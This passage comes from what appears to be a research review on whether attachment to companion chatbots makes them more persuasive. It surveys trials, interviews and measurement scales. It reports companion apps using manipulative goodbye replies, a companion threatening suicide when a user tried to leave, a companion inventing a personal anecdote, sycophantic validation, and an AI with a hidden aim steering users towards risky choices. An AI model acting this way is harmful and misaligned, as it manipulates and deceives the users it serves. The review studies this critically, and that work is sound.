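Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But even if only two-fifths of that effect lasted a month, as in the single-session experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, still four times the effect of the covert arguments.

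The covert arguments could have failed because few people encountered them or because they didn't convince the people who did. Their average effect, 0.034, was about 9% of the effect of the open conversations. That could mean that about one person in eleven encountered a covert argument as convincing as an open conversation, that everybody encountered one about a tenth as convincing, or something in between. Low exposure seems more likely to account for most of the gap, because the chatbot waited for users to raise the topic, and people using a chatbot for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet rarely bring up economic policy.

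Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues had already argued that studies of persuasion should account for whether people receive a message as well as whether they accept it. Velez and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for a general-purpose chatbot that people use mostly for tasks.

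That argument is less convincing for companion chatbots, because a chatbot like Mira can bring up the congestion charge before its user does, and the user may spend an hour a day in the app. The covert trial can't show how often attached users would tolerate this.

Low exposure also means that the trial would probably have missed the effect of attachment, even if attachment had doubled the chatbot's persuasiveness. Suppose one user in ten encountered the argument and those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, which gives the observed average of 0.034. If attachment doubled the effect on those users, the average would rise to 0.068, an increase of only 0.034. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be larger than that, between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier attitudes predicted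 their later ones.

Everyone who had the open conversation had already spent eight weeks with a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether familiarity made the arguments more persuasive. Testing that would have required a second group who had the conversation with the same chatbot but without the eight weeks beforehand. That comparison still would not have isolated the effect of attachment, since people can be familiar with a chatbot without being attached to it.

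### Companion trials with no persuasion attempt

In other trials, researchers tried to create something like a friendship but never had the chatbot try to change anyone's mind. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They chose three weeks partly because earlier research suggests a relationship with a chatbot forms after about a week of regular contact. That fits the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people's sense of the AI as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week.

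Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to humanise the chatbot, and that humanising it makes it affect their social lives.

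The evidence for that sequence is weak. The researchers randomised who used Replika, but not who saw it as humanlike, and participants judged for themselves how Replika affected their lives. Someone who enjoyed the three weeks might have rated the chatbot as both more humanlike and more beneficial. The main measure of impact also didn't distinguish harm from benefit, so a person who thought Replika had badly harmed their friendships could get the same score as one who thought it had greatly helped them.

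Still, the desire to connect is a plausible moderator of persuasion. It may lead people to treat a persona more like a person, and it can be measured before they meet the chatbot, so the chatbot can't have caused it. The trial didn't test whether it matters for persuasion, since Replika wasn't arguing for anything. Such a test would also need a comparison group that hears an argument from an unfamiliar chatbot, and this trial's comparison group played word games.

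Guingrich and Graziano also describe earlier trials in which people talked to a chatbot for three to five weeks, either for five or ten minutes a day or once every three days. By their account, only one of these trials had a comparison group, whose members used AI and the internet as usual.

A smaller experiment at Singapore Management University, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), had 52 people talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening for five days and keep a journal for another five, in random order. They rated technology as more empathic and more lifelike after talking to ChatGPT than after journaling, but no more humanlike. Their general attitudes to AI did not differ between the two, and their self-esteem was higher after journaling.

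"Attitudes" here means attitudes to AI, which the chatbot wasn't trying to improve. With 52 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest change in attitudes. Of the 86 people who signed up, 34 dropped out or were excluded, many because they missed the briefing or didn't follow the instructions. Those who remained may have been more willing than most to chat with an AI every night. They also answered no questions before the first week, so a difference between the two weeks could come from the journaling as easily as from ChatGPT. For example, self-esteem could be higher after journaling because journaling raised it, even if the chatbot had no effect.

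### The missing combination

A trial of relational amplification has to randomly assign people to two groups, make one group more attached to the chatbot than the other, and measure how much an argument persuades each group. The table includes two earlier trials: the three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and the month-long trial of Laura, the exercise adviser.

| Trial | What chance decided | Was there a persuasion attempt? | Result for persuasion |
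|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Strength of relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Yes, on policies, moral dilemmas and donations | Analyses of influence held for a separate paper |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Covert argument, open argument or neither | Yes, on an economic policy | Tiny for covert argument, large for open argument |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika or word games | No | None |
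| Singapore experiment, five days per condition | Order of ChatGPT and journaling | No | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Mostly endorsed what users already thought | No test of a new argument |
| Bickmore and Picard, one month | Relational Laura, businesslike Laura or no Laura | Yes, to exercise more | No detectable gain from the relational manner |

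The Laura trial is the only one in the table that randomised the relationship, included an attempt to persuade people and has reported the outcome. But it was small, used scripted software and measured walking rather than opinions. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also randomised the relationship and included persuasion, but it used a modern language model, had far more participants and measured attitudes. Its unpublished results are therefore the most relevant existing evidence.

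Even a clear null result from those data would not rule out a large effect among the most devoted users of companion apps, because relationship-seeking raised separation distress by only 6 points out of 100. Suppose that moving from no distress to the maximum made a person 10 points more responsive to the chatbot's arguments, which would roughly double the effect of a typical conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. If responsiveness rose in proportion to distress, a 6-point increase in distress would increase persuasion by 0.6 points, which would be nearly as hard to detect as the benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalisation. Repeated conversations with the same person would give Kirk and colleagues some extra precision, but a month of mild attachment could still show almost no effect.

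## What companion-app users report and how they behave

Trials have so far produced only mild attachment to chatbots, but some companion-app users say they feel closer to a chatbot than to most people. If a bond makes a chatbot more persuasive, the effect should be easiest to see in these users. Researchers have mostly asked them about their feelings and rarely about whether a chatbot changed their opinions. Experiments modelled on companion apps do show that a chatbot can influence people in another way, by using a well-chosen reply to keep them talking after they have said goodbye.

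### Surveys that measured the bond

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users about how they saw their AI companion, how they interacted with it and how it affected them psychologically. The psychological effects covered were the intensity of the relationship, attachment, and signs of dependence such as feeling bad when use stops. These effects were most closely associated with seeing the companion as able to think and act, having a parasocial experience with it, and engaging actively in the conversations. They didn't include following advice, changing an opinion or spending money.

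In a follow-up, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot called Study Bot. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but their ratings of the two began to converge in the third week. How people saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

This suggests that how people relate to a chatbot depends partly on the person. Part of what looks like a woman's attachment to Mira may be a readiness to bond with any chatbot that talks to her regularly. The result could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because the people who found Study Bot least like their companion dropped out (retention in the follow-up was 76%).

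*It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots* reports a survey of 598 chatbot users in 64 countries. Users who saw a chatbot as more human were more parasocially attached to it. What they got out of the chatbot and how they interacted with it statistically accounted for part of this link. In the statistical model, seeing a chatbot as human leads to attachment, but people who have grown fond of a chatbot may also start to see it as more human. The survey doesn't show whether more humanlike chatbots have more influence, because the outcome it measured was attachment.

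The survey by Manoli and colleagues comes slightly closer to measuring influence. Participants, who had used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week for at least a month, ranked 16 possible uses, including advice. But a high ranking for advice would show only that people asked for it, not whether they followed it.

Replika users also viewed AI more positively than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious. Months with a companion may have improved their view of AI, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to try a companion app. The Replika users were also older (39 on average, against 32), so the groups differed in more than their choice of app.

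### Sixteen young adults with chatbot partners

Interviews can pick up influence that a questionnaire leaves out. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The interviews covered how the relationship developed and how it affected the person's life and their view of relationships. Several people described being influenced, although the interviews weren't designed to measure persuasion.

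One woman told her companion chatbot that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was smart and protected her from getting hurt. She accepted this, trusted the chatbot more and began to seek its judgement more often. Another woman turned to hers because it would always say she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

In both cases agreement seems to have strengthened the relationship, as it did in the sycophancy experiments. In the first case, the woman's attitude may also have changed, since the companion gave her a kinder way to judge her own behaviour. But it's much easier to persuade someone that their faults are strengths than to pay a congestion charge.

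The closest case to a user following a companion's advice involved a restaurant recommendation. A user who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photo of the place, and it told her about a good restaurant nearby. She later found the restaurant and asked how the companion had known about it. It said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew this was made up, but she felt less lonely anyway.

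Some users also changed their beliefs about the companion itself. One asked hers whether it would look for her if it came into the real world. It said it would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". As with the belief in AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues measured, the chatbot's claims were about itself, so her response doesn't show that it could persuade her about anything else.

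People described paying for their relationship with a companion, and nobody in the published accounts bought an unrelated product because a companion recommended it. One man thought $40 was worth paying for a companion that said its family had also failed to accept its autism. Another user's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to pay for more messages after using up her free ones trying to win it back. Chen and Hiniker point out that such arguments could be profitable, but the interviews can't show that the company designed them to make money.

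Some companions also resisted when users tried to leave. A woman who planned to delete the app after an exam had second thoughts because of how her companion reacted when she said goodbye. When another woman wanted to end the relationship because her companion had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her and made her reluctant to try an AI relationship again.

Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so this resistance doesn't always work. Chen and Hiniker found participants through online communities and approached some who had posted about their experiences. People with dramatic stories are probably more likely to post, so the interviews are evidence that these experiences occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

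### Keeping people in the conversation

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) audits how companion apps respond to a goodbye and tests experimentally whether those responses work. A preliminary study found that nearly a quarter of users on three apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives an app a chance to respond.

For the audit, the researchers held short conversations with six apps and ended each with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently classified them. In five of the apps, 37% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, were manipulative, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.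 The researchers said goodbye after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so the apps used these tactics before a relationship had time to develop.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a prewritten goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

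| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
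| A hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint (describes grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics tested kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The hook kept them longest, and it also put them off the app the least. The experiments didn't test ignoring the goodbye altogether, which accounted for the remaining 3% of manipulative replies in the audit.

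Participants rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hook, but enjoyment and guilt didn't explain why people carried on. Angrier participants sent more messages but didn't spend more time, which fits people writing a quick complaint and leaving. Many others were just being polite. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were going.

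These explanations are less certain than the effects. Participants rated their feelings after the extra conversation, so someone who had spent two minutes arguing with Jessie may have remembered being angrier than they were at first. The hook also leaves a sentence unfinished, so most people would ask "what is it?" no matter who said it. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may have had no strong wish to leave.

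None of this is evidence of attitude change. Jessie made no argument, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants' opinions on any issue had changed. People who stay to complain probably haven't become more receptive to what the chatbot tells them.

The tactics could still aid persuasion because they keep users talking longer. Mira could say "before you go, one more thing" and use the extra minute to argue for the congestion charge. But the tactics might not keep working. De Freitas reports that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

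The hook doesn't need a bond to work either. In another experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hook kept both groups talking, and the difference between them was too small to detect. Ten extra minutes is too little time to build much of a relationship, so this doesn't show whether months of attachment would strengthen the effect. But if Mira's user stays after saying goodbye, we can't assume that affection is the reason. A bond is more likely to matter by making users feel guilty about leaving. Guilt played no detectable part among people who had just met Jessie, but several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt responsible for their companion's feelings.

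### A field experiment with real users

In *AI with Friends?*, Jeong and Jung (2025) ran an experiment on a commercial South Korean platform where people chat with AI characters. They randomly assigned several thousand users to messages in which the character mentioned other people in its life, using phrases such as "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend".

Mentioning these social ties increased engagement, mainly because users who replied went on to talk more. Mentioning close friends didn't consistently increase engagement more than mentioning more distant ones. The depth of a user's existing relationship with the character didn't systematically change the effect either.

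Among studies of existing users, this one comes closest to testing attachment as a moderator, because it randomly assigned messages to people who already had relationships with their companions. Its preliminary result counts against the idea that attached users respond more strongly to whatever a persona says. But it is weak evidence about persuasion, because a remark about a friend contains no argument and the study measured how much people talked.

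A real difference might also have gone undetected for ordinary reasons. The users with the deepest relationships may already have been talking so much that one message could hardly add to it. And showing that an effect differs between two groups takes many more people than showing that it exists.

### Grief when a persona changes

Users who are attached to a persona should be upset when they lose it, as sometimes happens without warning in a product update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT users, covering the 30 days before and after two updates. Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

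The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

This is better evidence than an ordinary survey because the change was sudden and the users' personalities didn't change with it. But the figures are shares of posts, not of people, and an unpopular update brings out angry customers who otherwise post little. Replika had also removed a feature that some users were paying for. The expressions of loss are stronger evidence of attachment than the general negativity, because people don't usually say that ordinary software has become someone else.

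Other research describes similar reactions, also among people likely to have them. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports on 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o, whose members wrote about the model as they might about a dead friend. People who join such a campaign are the ones who minded the loss most. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also found grief comparable to that of losing a person, and argues that companies should design endings that give users some closure.

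*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* instead compares the anger and distress of Replika users to withdrawal, which would make these reactions closer to a behavioural addiction than to bereavement. Forum posts can't show which interpretation is right, because people may well write the same things whether they are grieving or in withdrawal.

These reactions suggest a limit on how an operator could use a user's attachment to persuade them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study that followed 25 Replika users over time. When updates or faults changed the persona, users lost trust in it, and some abandoned the relationship. An operator that altered Mira to promote a congestion charge might destroy the trust it was relying on. The risk is presumably greatest when the persona's manner changes. If Mira kept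 its jokes and memories and changed only its view of the congestion charge, its user might not notice.

### Are these bonds attachment?

Psychologists often use "attachment" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where anyone who grieves for a chatbot was attached to it. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone we want to stay close to (proximity maintenance), turn to when upset (safe haven), and are distressed to lose (separation distress). Their support also makes us confident enough to explore the world (secure base).

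De Freitas argued in a May 2026 working paper that companion users show all four. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises the evidence. In a study of 14 Replika users, people made the app part of their bedtime or lunch routine. In another study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated their relationship with the assistant below their human relationships. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, constantly affirm users and almost never reject them.

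Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more cautious in their critical review of 12 studies. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They say researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, and treat care robots and modern chatbots as the same thing.

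The two sides disagree partly about what would count as proof. De Freitas finds evidence for each marker somewhere in the research. The strict view described in *Human-AI attachment* requires a chatbot to be both a safe haven and a secure base for the same person, which evidence collected from different people can't establish. One user may have a bedtime routine with Replika and another may mourn an update, without either becoming more confident in the outside world. The secure base seems hardest to demonstrate, since researchers would have to show that the chatbot made people bolder when they weren't using it.

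However, the review's conclusion is best read as "not yet demonstrated" rather than as evidence that such attachment is absent. The review covers work published or posted up to 2025 and isn't exhaustive. The records of its original database search were also lost, so every study had to be checked again. Attachment in the weaker, everyday sense has better support, at least among the committed users whom researchers tend to study.

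Different bonds should affect persuasion differently. If Mira is a secure base, her user might feel safe enough to consider an argument she would normally reject. If the user depends on Mira to relieve bad moods, she might agree just to keep the conversation pleasant. De Freitas also argues that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so the user might say she supports the charge to avoid disappointing Mira. In the last two cases, she could give a pollster a different answer from the one she gave Mira.

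### Why attached users might be easier to persuade anyway

Even if a survey asked the missing question and found that attached users were more likely to have changed their minds after talking to a chatbot, that wouldn't show that attachment was the reason, because people don't become attached at random.

Loneliness is one example. Dolan describes a survey of student Replika users in which 90% said they were lonely. In a hypothetical group of 500 lonely users and 500 others, three-quarters of the lonely users and a quarter of the others are attached to their chatbot. An argument for the congestion charge shifts lonely users' views by 8 points and the others' by 4, whether or not they are attached.

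| | Lonely users (move 8 points) | Other users (move 4 points) | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 375 | 125 | 7 points |
| Unattached | 125 | 375 | 5 points |

The attached users move 2 points further even though attachment has no effect. Comparing lonely people only with other lonely people would remove the gap in this example, but real users differ in many other ways. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported stronger emotional attachment to chatbots and more problematic use. Such people may also be quicker to agree with whoever they are talking to. General trust in AI could also produce such a gap, since Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more beforehand were easier to persuade.

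Adjusting for loneliness can remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure if the relationship with the chatbot changes how lonely people are. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people that linked longer chatbot sessions to greater loneliness through problematic use. If heavy use does make people lonelier, comparing only equally lonely people would leave out any effect of the relationship that works through loneliness.

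The bond may also be a result of influence. Mira's user might grow fond of Mira because its advice about her job turned out well. She might then accept its case for the charge because of that record, and an unfamiliar chatbot with the same record might persuade her just as well. Relational amplification needs roughly the opposite order, with attachment coming first, which is just as plausible. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a study of students who use chatbots for learning, argues that people can become attached through repeated conversation before they have judged how reliable a chatbot is, and that their attachment then makes them more willing to rely on its recommendations.

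The same pattern can appear without any persuasion if people who already agree with a chatbot are more likely to keep using it. Suppose 100 people start using Mira, which favours the charge, and half of them already support it. Opponents find the conversations irritating, and after six months 40 supporters and 20 opponents are left. Two-thirds of the remaining users now agree with Mira, up from half, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who stayed are probably also the most attached, so a survey would find that more attached users are more likely to agree with Mira.

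These biases could also understate the effect of attachment. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and attached users are mostly frequent users. If experience with chatbots makes people more resistant while attachment makes them more receptive, the two effects could cancel out and a survey would find no difference between attached and unattached users.

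## Creating and measuring attachment, trust and attitude change

People don't become attached to chatbots at random, so a researcher who wants to know what attachment does has to try to create more of it in one group than in another. They then have to check that the groups differ in attachment, and measure opinions in a way that attached users can't easily distort. Psychologists have tools for all of this, though they built many of them for relationships between people.

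### Creating closeness in fifteen minutes

The Fast Friends procedure is a well-established way to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people take turns answering the same questions, which become increasingly personal. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tried a 15-minute text version on 492 students in Germany. Some students answered eight small-talk questions, and others answered eight personal ones, on subjects such as their most treasured memory. After each answer, each student read their partner's answer to the same question.

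The partner seemed to be live, but the researchers had collected its answers beforehand, either from real people or from a language model playing invented students. Participants then rated their closeness with overlapping circles, as in Genç and colleagues' fundraising experiment, but with nine pictures to choose from instead of seven. These are the average scores among people who thought their partner was human:

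| Questions | Answers written by people | Answers written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Personal | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Closeness rose by 1.0 to 1.3 steps in each of the four groups, and all finished a little below the middle of the scale. After personal questions, people felt closer to the AI than to the humans, probably because its answers revealed more about feelings and relationships. The difference after small talk could be due to chance.

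Personal questions did not create more closeness than small talk overall. If a persuasion experiment used small talk as its low-closeness comparison, the two groups might feel equally close. Finding no extra persuasion in the personal-questions group would then not show whether closeness affects persuasion.

Companion-app users know they are talking to a machine, so results from participants who were told the same are more relevant to them. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, participants who were told their partner was an AI gave a final closeness rating of 3.7, compared with 4.2 for those who read answers from the same partners under a human label. Participants wrote shorter replies under the AI label, and the researchers suggest that people put less effort into talking to an AI. But closeness rose by 1.0 with the AI label and 1.2 with the human one, so more than half of the final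 gap was probably there before the personal questions began. Much of the reluctance to feel close to an AI therefore seems to come from what people expect of it.

*10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Szczuka, Dubé and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of the label. Its 307 participants read answers to a similar set of questions on a dating profile, without knowing that a language model had written all of them. This result may not conflict with the German experiment, where the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with 307 people split evenly between two labels would miss a gap of that size about four times in ten.

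Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) varied the chatbot's manner and the topic. In their first study, with 163 people, a warm and empathetic chatbot made people feel closer to it than either a default chatbot or a deliberately impersonal one did. The second study, with 158 people, crossed the warm and impersonal styles with deep and shallow topics, and warmth again increased closeness. Deeper topics led people to reveal more about themselves. People who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The researchers randomised style and topic depth but not how much people revealed, so feeling closer may also have led people to reveal more.

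In a persuasion experiment, varying the depth of the topics people discuss with Mira beforehand has an advantage over varying Mira's style. A warmer Mira would probably word its arguments differently, but if only the topics vary, Mira can make the same case to everyone in the same way.

None of these procedures creates anything like the bonds that form over months. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people, recruited mainly through Chinese social media, who were already emotionally involved with an AI. Most were young women, and 35 described the AI as a romantic partner. Thirty-three talked about reacting badly when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 25 described something like grief at losing their shared history. The researchers chose people with strong bonds, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary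 users. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot creates hardly any shared history to lose. A Fast Friends experiment can test whether early closeness makes a chatbot more persuasive, but its result may not hold for attachment.

### Measuring the bond

The overlapping circles take a few seconds to complete and agree fairly well with longer questionnaires. In the German experiment, their correlation with a closeness questionnaire was 0.72. But they don't show what kind of closeness somebody feels. A user who adores Mira and one who feels unable to stop talking to it might pick the same picture. Studies also use different versions, so a 4 out of 9 is not the same as a 4 out of 7.

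People filling in parasocial questionnaires rate, for example, whether they look forward to seeing a newsreader or feel comfortable with that person, as they would with a friend. Researchers can easily replace the newsreader with Mira, but the questions leave out much of what makes a chatbot different, such as seeming to remember the user and respond to them.

Attachment questions are mostly about need and loss. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people were sad that the week's conversations were over and whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions. They also asked about acting on the AI's advice, but researchers shouldn't include that question in an attachment score used to predict persuasion. People who follow the chatbot's advice would score as more attached because it had influenced them, so the score would correlate with persuasion even if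 attachment had no effect.

Early scales for attachment to AI adapted questionnaires about human partners. Some kept the distinction between anxious and avoidant attachment, and others measured the four markers of an attachment figure, such as being a safe haven. The wording doesn't always transfer well. For instance, fear that a partner will leave means something different when the partner is an app that might shut down.

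Chen and colleagues instead based their questions on what their interviewees told them, then tested the questionnaire on 673 Chinese users. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory has 20 questions in four groups:

- emotional realism, or experiencing the AI's care as genuine even while knowing it is a program
- separation anxiety
- emotional investment
- romantic intimacy

A single total could be misleading, so it would be better to report the four parts separately. Someone who thinks of Mira as a sister, for example, would score low on romantic intimacy however attached she was. Emotional realism also overlaps with relational trust, since both involve feeling that the AI cares, so a researcher who finds that this "attachment" score predicts trust may partly be measuring the same thing twice.

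*Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) developed a scale with 467 people who used AI socially. Participants gave their companion's name, and the survey inserted it into each statement, as in "My connection with Mira is its own reward". This keeps the answers about one persona instead of AI in general. Participants also reported when the relationship began and how many hours a week they chatted, and pasted in two conversations as evidence that the companion existed. But Banks defines companionship as a positive experience, so a user who is miserable with a companion and still can't leave might score low, although that dependence could make them easy to influence.

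A different kind of questionnaire measures how readily a person forms attachments. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a nine-question version of the Adult Attachment Scale, which covers comfort with closeness, confidence that others will be there when needed, and worry about being abandoned or unloved. A high score doesn't show that someone is attached to Mira, but people can complete the scale before they first use the chatbot, so researchers can check whether anxiously attached people respond differently to the same persona.

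Researchers can check all these self-reports against behaviour, such as whether people open the app without a reminder, turn to it after a bad day, or take unpaid time to say goodbye, as in the month-long trial. But behaviour can have causes other than attachment. De Freitas found that an unfinished sentence keeps people talking to a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. Time spent in the app is an especially poor measure of attachment in a persuasion study, because people who talk to Mira for longer have more chances to hear its arguments.

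### Why trust needs more than one scale

Suppose attached users rate the chatbot Mira 6 out of 7 for caring about them and 3 for knowing about transport policy, while new users rate it 3 for caring and 6 for knowledge. A researcher who averaged the two ratings would get 4.5 for both groups and conclude that trust was the same in each, so trust couldn't explain any difference in persuasion.

*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) introduces a scale that measures cognitive and affective trust separately. People rate an AI on 27 pairs of opposite adjectives. Eighteen pairs, such as incompetent–competent and unreliable–reliable, measure cognitive trust, which is mostly confidence in the AI's ability and reliability. The other nine, such as ignoring–caring and self-serving–altruistic, measure affective trust.

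Affective and cognitive trust usually rise and fall together. They had a correlation of 0.78 in the survey of 151 people that produced the scale. In a follow-up with 44 people, a caring chatbot scored 0.95 points higher than a less caring one on affective trust and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust, on a seven-point scale. People seem to assume that a chatbot that treats them kindly is also competent. So if a warmer Mira were more persuasive, researchers could not assume that affective trust was the reason.

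A single question about overall trust, such as "how much do you trust it?", could miss a large increase in the feeling that Mira cares. In the original survey, answers to such a question depended much more on cognitive than on affective trust. In a later experiment with 168 people, making an AI more caring had little effect on overall trust when it already seemed competent.

The affective scale also doesn't fully measure relational trust. Shang and colleagues dropped the word pairs malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere because they didn't clearly belong to one kind of trust. Dropping them makes statistical sense, but the scale then doesn't cover whether people think the AI means well, so researchers should ask about this separately.

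In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. From the third reply onwards, half the participants saw notices pointing out the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Everyone then rated the AI's intentions and used an established questionnaire, the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, to rate how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical it was.

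The notices lowered trust in the AI's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, ratings of its ethics by 0.85, and ratings of its capability by only 0.52. People's views of the AI's intentions seem to have changed more than their views of its ability. But all the ratings fell, which again suggests that one overall impression affects every answer.

### Measuring a change of mind

Smith and colleagues had people use two sliders before and after the conversation, one to rate how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, and the other to rate their confidence in that answer. Belief moved 15.3 points in the direction the AI was pushing without the notices and 3.3 points with them, but confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. The notices prevented most of the change in belief but didn't stop people from becoming surer of their answers, which a study with only the first slider would have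 missed.

As in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, some of the shift in both groups probably came from extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, because participants chose their topic from those they had rated lowest. The notices may therefore have reduced persuasion by more than the reported 78%. If 3 points of each group's shift were drift, the notices removed nearly all the persuasion. A third group who had an unrelated conversation would have shown how much drift there was.

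Researchers would need several questions each about attitudes and beliefs on the congestion charge, so that one careless answer matters less. At least one belief question should be about something the researchers can check.

Researchers also need to repeat the questions later, because much of a chatbot's effect fades within a month. A companion chatbot may keep arguing during that time. If support for the charge is still high after four weeks, the effect of the first argument may have lasted, or Mira may have repeated the argument since. To measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts, researchers would have to stop Mira from raising the subject again and check the chat logs to make sure. To measure the effect of a persona that keeps arguing, they should let Mira continue and count how often the subject comes up.

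Real decisions are harder to fake than opinions, so researchers can invite people to sign a petition, respond to a consultation or give away part of a bonus. They can also ask whether people intend to act on the advice, as Smith and colleagues did, but people may not do what they intend.

Even a decision involving real money is a poor measure if too many participants make the same choice. In the German experiment, participants played a trust game, in which a player hands money to a partner who may or may not return some of it. Nearly half handed over the maximum, so the researchers couldn't tell whether some of them trusted their partner more than others did, and dropped the game from the analysis. A petition that almost everybody signs could have the same problem. A small pilot study would usually reveal it before the main experiment.

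### Collecting answers away from the persona

People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. With a companion chatbot, they may also give the answer they think the persona wants. If Mira argues for the charge and then asks whether its user supports it, the user might say yes because saying no would feel unkind. Some of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed felt guilty about neglecting their AI, and a few comforted it when it seemed upset. Such guilt could easily lead users to say they agree when they haven't been persuaded.

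This kind of politeness would look exactly like relational amplification, because attached users have more reason to be polite. Suppose half of each group answers inside the chat and half in a separate survey, and researchers find these (invented) persuasion effects:

| Where people answer | Attached users | Unattached users | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the chat with Mira | 9 points | 5 points | 4 points |
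| In a separate survey | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point |

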